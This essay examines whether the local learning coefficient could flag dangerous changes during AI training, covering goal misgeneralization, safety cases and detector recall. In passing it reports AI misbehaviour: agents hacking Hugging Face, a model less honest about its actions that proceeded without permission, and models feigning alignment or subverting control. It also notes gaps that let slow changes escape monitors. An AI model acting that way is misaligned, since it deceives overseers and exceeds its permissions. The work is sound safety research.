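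Suppose a mouse in a gridworld is trained with the cheese always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then take the same paths and earn the same reward, so no measurement of training performance can distinguish the two policies. Elliott and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a network trained this way learns to go to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the model still navigates competently but toward the wrong place.

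Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment needs a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure. Their central reason is that many parameter settings can fit the training data equally well while computing their answers in different ways, and the differences appear only on unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that testing alone can't give assurance about a system that people will use in situations the tests didn't cover.

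Their second argument concerns simplicity. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers a simpler solution to a more accurate one for as long as

difference in λ > (n / log n) × difference in loss

Suppose the simpler of two solutions has the wrong goal, which changes its behaviour in only one example in a million, where it raises the loss by 1 nat. The average loss then differs by 0.000001. With a million examples, the simpler solution is still favoured if its λ is lower by more than about 0.07. With a billion examples, the gap in λ must exceed about 48, which is less than the total rise in the two-layer language model's LLC during training. If the two goals never lead to different behaviour on the training data, the simpler solution is favoured however much data there is.

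Even a perfectly specified training objective might produce the wrong goal, at least in a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this danger is real because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a crude rule that fits most of the data would be simpler. Elliott and colleagues add that gathering resources may be easier to represent than many task-specific policies, since it helps with so many tasks. They suggest that some reward models learn to prefer longer answers for a similar reason, because length is a simple pattern that often agrees with human judgments of quality.

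The argument is incomplete because nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same language model, and the goal that is simpler to state doesn't necessarily have the lower λ. It is also uncertain, here as elsewhere, whether conclusions about a Bayesian learner apply to SGD.

The emergent-misalignment experiments offer some indirect evidence about which solutions training tends to reach. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to be harmful in general more efficiently and more stably than it can learn to give harmful advice in only one narrow area. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a solution that fits the harmful data without changing the model's broader behaviour. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the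 model out of one minimum and perhaps into another.

They looked for runs with both lower training loss and better alignment than another run. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they added more test questions, which suggests much of it was noise. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima may all produce broad misalignment. Either way, the result fits the idea that training strongly favours the broad solution, but it doesn't show that degeneracy is the reason.

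### Would one number reveal which goal the model learned?

A small example shows why the LLC can't do this in general. Suppose a model rates each possible move of the mouse as w₁ times the progress toward the cheese plus w₂ times the progress toward the corner, and the correct rating is the progress toward the cheese. During training the cheese is always in the corner, so the two kinds of progress are equal and the rating depends only on w₁ + w₂. The loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so it is zero whenever the weights add up to 1.

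With weights (1, 0), the model heads for the cheese, and with weights (0, 1), it heads for the corner. Both settings have zero loss. Both also have an LLC of 1/2, because the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other. SGD noise could also move the weights along the line between them, which would completely change the model's goal without changing the loss or the LLC.

Changing the probe set doesn't help much. If it includes episodes in which the cheese is away from the corner, the corner-seeking model has a high loss on them, so an ordinary test shows the problem without the LLC. If nobody knows the right answers for those episodes, a developer could instead measure how fast the model's own answers change as she varies the weights. For both models, though, the loss would then be quadratic in both directions and λ would be 1.

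Real networks aren't this symmetrical, and different goals can have different values of λ. In the gridworld with mixed cheese positions, the average LLC was 126 for the mouse that headed for the corner and 329 for the one that headed for the cheese, so the change of goal did show up in the curve. But the LLC values alone don't show which goal the network has. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases by comparing the network's policy with each candidate policy over all 14,520 possible states.

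The direction of the change doesn't help either. If the designer wanted the mouse to find the cheese, the mouse was misaligned during the quiet middle phase. The jump in the LLC came when its goal *improved*, so an alarm set to detect rises would have gone off at the moment the problem went away. Other cases go the other way:

| Case | Change in the LLC | Behaviour on inputs that were rare or absent in training |
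|---|---|---|
| Mouse switches from the corner to the cheese | Rises | Moves closer to what the designer wanted |
| Regression model trained on a limited set of rules comes to memorize them | Rises | Moves further away |
| Regression model, LR3 and LR4 | Falls | Gets worse on large inputs |
| Mouse, last phase | Falls | Hardly changes |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the second case, which comes from Carroll and colleagues (2025). During training, the transformer first approached a solution that can infer new rules, then settled on one that memorizes the rules in its training data and has a higher LLC. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC can separate two kinds of generalization in a transformer, but here too the researchers knew in advance what the two solutions were.

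A single estimate can be quite informative with that kind of knowledge. Suppose a developer has already trained many mice, labelled their goals, and found that the estimates for each goal follow a bell curve, with the averages above and the reported standard deviations of 47 and 85. If she classified any new mouse with an estimate above about 198 as cheese-seeking, she would misclassify about 6 per cent of the mice with each goal. To do the same for a language model, she would need a similar collection of runs with known goals, trained under the same conditions, but nobody has labelled examples of the goals that worry her most.

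Estimates for individual parts of the network might carry more information than one for the whole. Elliott and colleagues suggest that estimates for single layers could reveal structure that isn't visible in a policy's behaviour. This would be worth testing on the case where the cheese is always in the corner, by training some networks to seek the cheese and others to seek the corner, then checking whether their layer estimates differ on episodes where both take the same path. If the estimates didn't differ, there would be little reason to expect them to separate an honest language model from one that only behaves honestly in training.

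## What could a developer do with an alarm, and what would it prove?

A jump in the LLC curve doesn't show what a model has learned. To use the alarm, a developer has to find the change, test the model before and after it, and then decide whether to continue, change the training data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have tried parts of this in small models, but nobody appears to have published an attempt at the whole procedure on a large one.

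### Finding what changed

The developer starts with the checkpoints before and after the jump. If they are far apart, she can resume training from the earlier one and save more often, which narrows the interval. She then has to search the network. Estimating the LLC separately for every head of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, at just these two checkpoints, would take more than a third as much computation as the whole training run.

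A search in two rounds would take much less compute. She could estimate the LLC of each of the model's 32 layers at both checkpoints, then do the same for the 32 heads in the layer that changed most. This takes 128 estimates, equivalent to about 3,200 training steps. The first round could miss a change spread thinly over several layers, and an induction mechanism always spans at least two, so she would be wise to examine the heads in more than one layer.

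She also needs to know which data the change concerns. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes two tools for this. Influence functions estimate how the model's loss on one sample would change if training had given slightly more weight to another, and Hoogland considers them the natural way to find the samples responsible for a transition. For the other tool, researchers arrange susceptibilities in a table with a row for each sample and a column for each head, then break the table down into its main patterns. In a small language model, the second-strongest pattern separated the heads of the induction mechanism from all the others, and the samples most strongly associated with it were repeated text.

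The researchers could recognize this result because they already knew the mechanism. Suppose a developer finds that three attention heads and a cluster of chemistry texts are involved in a jump. She would know where to look, but not whether the model had learned to name compounds or to plan a synthesis. No established method can identify a previously undescribed ability from a list of heads and texts.

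### Testing both checkpoints

The developer would then give both checkpoints the same tests, so that she could attribute any difference to the training between them. If she runs 50 tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, two or three will seem to show a change even if the model is the same. She would have to repeat the tests that show a change, using fresh questions.

Pretraining checkpoints are hard to test because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. She could briefly fine-tune a copy of each one, but nobody has established how much fine-tuning brings out an ability without teaching it. The model may also hold information it can't yet output, as Pythia-1B did early in training.

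A change in goals is harder to confirm than a new capability. If a model was aligned at the first checkpoint and only pretending to be aligned at the second, ordinary tests would show no difference in behaviour, and the developer might wrongly dismiss a correct alarm.

### Continuing, changing the data or going back

While investigating the alarm, the developer has to decide whether to keep training. Pausing delays training for as long as the investigation takes, whereas continuing loses that time only if she later decides to go back to an earlier checkpoint. So the reason to pause is what the model might do in the meantime. During pretraining it only predicts text, so the risk of continuing is small. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model takes actions and can do damage before anyone understands the alarm.

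OpenAI held back training for this kind of reason in August 2026. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and it had early evidence that its coming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. OpenAI based these decisions on the incident and the capability estimate, not on a measure of how training was progressing.

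If the developer decides to continue, she needs a standard for what counts as a satisfactory explanation. She should set it before the run, since it's easy to accept a weak explanation when a run is expensive and behind schedule.

A developer who changes the data has to predict the effect. Hoogland describes an experiment in which a colleague altered the training data to try to remove one feature from a model, and compares it to biologists knocking out a gene to find out what it does. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to choose data that give a model exactly the properties they specify, an approach he calls patterning. For now, it is hard to foresee side effects like the shortcut that Minniti and colleagues' network seemed to take.

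Going back to an earlier checkpoint is technically easy, but it won't help much by itself. All five of Hoogland and colleagues' language models went through the same first four stages, so a run resumed on the same data would probably develop the same structure again. It is also unclear how far back to go, because a mechanism can start to form thousands of steps before it affects behaviour.

OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests because it was less honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for new reinforcement learning runs. It can do this without knowing when in training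 the problems began, because it would be restarting the whole reinforcement learning phase.

Restoring old parameters may not undo everything, because the later model may already have produced training data for other models or graded their answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so they can remove the effects.

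### What developers do during training now

No AI company appears to have reported using the LLC to monitor the training of a commercial model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reported that developers typically test for dangerous capabilities during training and before and after deployment. Some have set the schedule by compute or time. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

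An alarm could make such a schedule more efficient. If a developer tests a model every 18 days during a 90-day run, an ability that appears at a random time waits nine days on average for its first test. If alarms led to immediate tests for half of these abilities, the average wait would fall to four and a half days. But testing sooner helps only if the developer has a test that reveals the ability.

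Developers also examine how checkpoints behave. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* describes guidelines under which developers would use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and find gaps. They would also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which the run can't continue. Tracking test recognition addresses a weakness of behavioural testing that the LLC doesn't solve.

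OpenAI's live monitoring is the closest existing equivalent to an alarm on internal signals. Help Net Security reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, they must pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers.

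A classifier checks for behaviour that somebody has already identified as worrying, and its alert comes with a transcript that investigators can read. An LLC alarm can respond to a change that nobody anticipated, but it gives investigators only a number. It would also be too slow for a 30-minute rule, because one estimate for a large model can take hours.

### Comparing checkpoints feature by feature

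A developer can also compare the features inside two checkpoints to see what changed. Researchers record both models' internal states on the same text, then train a small network to describe each state as a combination of a few features from a large shared list. They can often name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. Features active only in the later checkpoint are candidates for what the model has learned.

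Unlike the LLC, this method outputs a list of describable patterns. But the list can be very long, because many features shift between any two checkpoints, and its length doesn't show which shifts matter. The extra network can also make mistakes, such as missing a feature or listing one as new when both checkpoints contain it. Like the LLC, the method can't reveal an ability that the model doesn't use on the chosen text.

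The two methods would work well together, because a developer could use the LLC to find the pair of checkpoints most worth comparing, and the comparison would give them something to interpret. Nobody seems to have tested whether pairs chosen with the LLC contain more important new features than pairs chosen at random, although the experiment would take fairly little compute on small models.

### Where an alarm fits in a safety case

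A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify deployment (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run.

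The LLC is better suited to these reviews than to live monitoring. By the time a developer writes the case for the next phase of training, she has the whole curve for the last one, so recognizing a plateau a few thousand steps late doesn't matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a later description of its practice, also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external release. Reviewers could also look at a curve at these points.

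An alarm could show that earlier evidence is out of date. Suppose a developer's safety case for the model at step 60,000 relies on tests of the checkpoint at step 50,000. The developer is assuming that nothing important changed in between. A jump in the LLC at step 55,000 would undermine that assumption and justify repeating the tests, even if nobody knew the cause.

A second possible use is in investigating deception. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make, including that training never gave the model an incentive to subvert their control over it. The evidence for this claim has to come mainly from the training tasks and rewards, which can span enormous numbers of episodes. An alarm could help investigators choose which part of the run to examine first. It couldn't support the claim itself,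 because a model can learn subversion gradually or in a jump that looks like any other.

OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, but the main test of the LLC in that setting so far is the gridworld mouse.

### What silence would prove

When an LLC-based detector flags nothing dangerous, how strongly this supports the claim that the model learned nothing dangerous depends on the detector's recall. If a run contains two dangerous transitions and the detector catches each one independently with probability r, it misses at least one with probability 1 − r².

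| Recall | Chance of missing at least one of two | Chance of missing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 36% | 67% |
| 90% | 19% | 41% |
| 97.5% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance of missing at least one of two transitions below 5 per cent, the developer needs a recall of about 97.5 per cent. Demonstrating that recall with 95 per cent confidence would take 119 independent detections without a miss. Nobody has measured the LLC's recall on a large model.

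A detector may also miss both transitions for the same reason, such as a probe set that contains no text on the relevant subject. In the extreme case, a detector with 90 per cent recall catches both transitions in 90 per cent of runs and neither in the other 10 per cent. The chance of missing at least one is then only 10 per cent, but the chance of missing both is also 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the misses were independent.

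The absence of an alarm is still some evidence against a dangerous transition if the detector's recall is known. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a run produced one dangerous transition. If the detector has a recall of 50 per cent and raises no alarm, the chance falls to 11 per cent. With a recall of 90 per cent, it falls to 2.4 per cent. If the recall is unknown, the developer can't say how far it falls, and if the detector can't detect transitions of that kind, the chance doesn't fall at all.

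A useful detector would raise alarms in every full training run, because every large language model goes through harmless transitions such as the formation of induction heads. The developer could therefore claim only that it had investigated every alarm and found a harmless explanation. The investigation could also be wrong. If the detector flags 90 per cent of dangerous transitions, and investigators recognize 80 per cent of the flagged ones as dangerous, the developer would correctly identify only 72 per cent of dangerous transitions. With two such transitions, it would miss at least one 48 per cent of the time.

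OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that no single safeguard has to be reliable, and an LLC monitor could be one more layer. If their failures were independent, behavioural tests that miss 20 per cent of dangerous changes and an LLC monitor that misses 50 per cent would together miss 10 per cent. They would probably miss more than that, because both depend on people choosing the right text. If the test suite and the probe set both left out an unfamiliar subject, both would miss a dangerous change in it.

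Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under strong pressure to continue, and companies could carry on as before with a stamp of approval. His argument concerns cases for deployment, but it applies at least as well to a case based on a curve that few reviewers could interpret. A smooth LLC curve might look like scientific evidence of safety while providing almost none, so developers would do better not to cite the absence of an alarm in a safety case until they have measured the detector's recall.

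### Warnings that nobody can interpret

Even a correct alarm may have no effect if people don't know what it means. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection through the story of the submersible *Titan*. OceanGate, the company that built it, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited this monitoring when people said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds, too quickly for monitoring to be enough, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency, and after several more dives the hull imploded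 in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The critics argue that OceanGate had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to judge which readings were dangerous, so an optimist could always explain a reading away. They say AI developers are in the same position and can't risk learning from a disaster as submarine builders did. Frequent harmless alarms would make matters worse. If one alarm in a hundred concerned something dangerous, an engineer who dismissed them all would be right 99 per cent of the time.

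Proponents of early detection have their own engineering analogy, monitoring the steel vessel that holds a nuclear reactor's core. Neutrons gradually make the steel brittle. Engineers predict how fast this will happen, then monitor the vessel to check. One method is to listen for the stress waves that a growing crack gives off. If a wave reaches one sensor 20 microseconds before another, the crack is about 12 centimetres closer to the first. Operators can respond by reducing power, heating the steel to reverse some of the damage or retiring the vessel. This kind of embrittlement has never caused a reactor disaster.

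Both the submersible and the reactor vessels had acoustic sensors, but nuclear engineers also understand how their steel becomes brittle, regulators set limits in advance, and operators have agreed responses when a vessel approaches those limits. LLC monitoring has a sensor and little of the rest, so for now it resembles the submersible more than the proponents' analogy suggests. One advantage over both is that a developer can stop a training run at any point and restore an earlier checkpoint.

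Hoogland compares AI with steam engines. In 1817 a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people, and a committee of the British Parliament recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The theory of heat that explained the engines came decades later. He compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems, and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The history shows that practical safeguards can help before a theory exists, which answers part of the critics' objection. But engineers knew that too much pressure bursts a boiler, and we have no comparable knowledge linking a value of the LLC to danger. Hoogland himself uses the story to argue that testing alone won't be enough in the long run, and that AI needs its own equivalent of thermodynamics.

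A developer could make alarms harder to dismiss by adopting a rule to stop any training run after an unexplained alarm. The rule doesn't require a theory of what the alarm means, but it could be very hard to follow, because a strict version would stop most runs. Even the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied had a final stage of training that they couldn't explain. A looser rule that required a fixed set of extra tests after each alarm would be workable, but its value would depend on the quality of the tests.

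### Slow change

The reactor analogy is also relevant to the objection that slow change raises no alarm. Embrittlement is slow, so nuclear engineers compare the total damage so far with a limit instead of waiting for a jump. A developer could similarly compare each checkpoint with the last one she fully evaluated, as well as with the one just before it. If the LLC rose by 0.1 at each of 100 checkpoints, no single step would look unusual, but the total rise of 10 would be larger than the 8.62 that accompanied the formation of induction heads in the small language model.

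The LLC rose smoothly through most of the Pythia runs, so an alarm triggered by a set total rise would go off at fairly regular intervals. The developer would then be testing the model on a schedule, as she does already. Some slow changes might also leave the LLC unchanged, for example if a model's weights drifted from one goal to another along a line of equal loss. She would therefore still need scheduled evaluations however good the alarm became, and they would catch a slow change only if someone had thought to test for the ability or behaviour in question.

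### Could the research speed up capabilities?

A better understanding of how training works might help people build more powerful models as much as it helps them build safe ones. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Murfet in their 2024 interview. Murfet called it a very difficult question and said his answer could look foolish within six months, since a theoretical advance can suddenly explain a lot.

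His reply depended on whether progress in AI needs theory. If existing methods can reach dangerous levels of capability without new insight, more theoretical research adds little danger. If progress stalls until somebody understands learning better, a theory relating data to a network's structure could help people design better architectures and so restart progress. He thought the evidence favoured the first case, because progress in deep learning had needed almost no theory, whereas alignment might need it. He would reconsider if progress reached a plateau and theory seemed likely to end that plateau. OpenAI, describing its practice in November 2026, said that frontier capabilities are "rapidly accelerating", so by his test the research still looks justified.

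Some parts of this work could speed up capabilities research more than others. An alarm alone helps a capabilities researcher little, because the loss and ordinary benchmarks already show her most of what she wants to know. The tools for responding to an alarm are more useful to her. If one developer can find the samples that produced an ability and remove them to prevent it, another can add more of them to produce it sooner. Hoogland describes patterning as a way to choose a model's capabilities as well as its values, and he regards alignment techniques in general as ordinary training methods with different data. Murfet admitted that it was hard to say exactly how the theory would help alignment, which makes it difficult to weigh the benefit against the risk.
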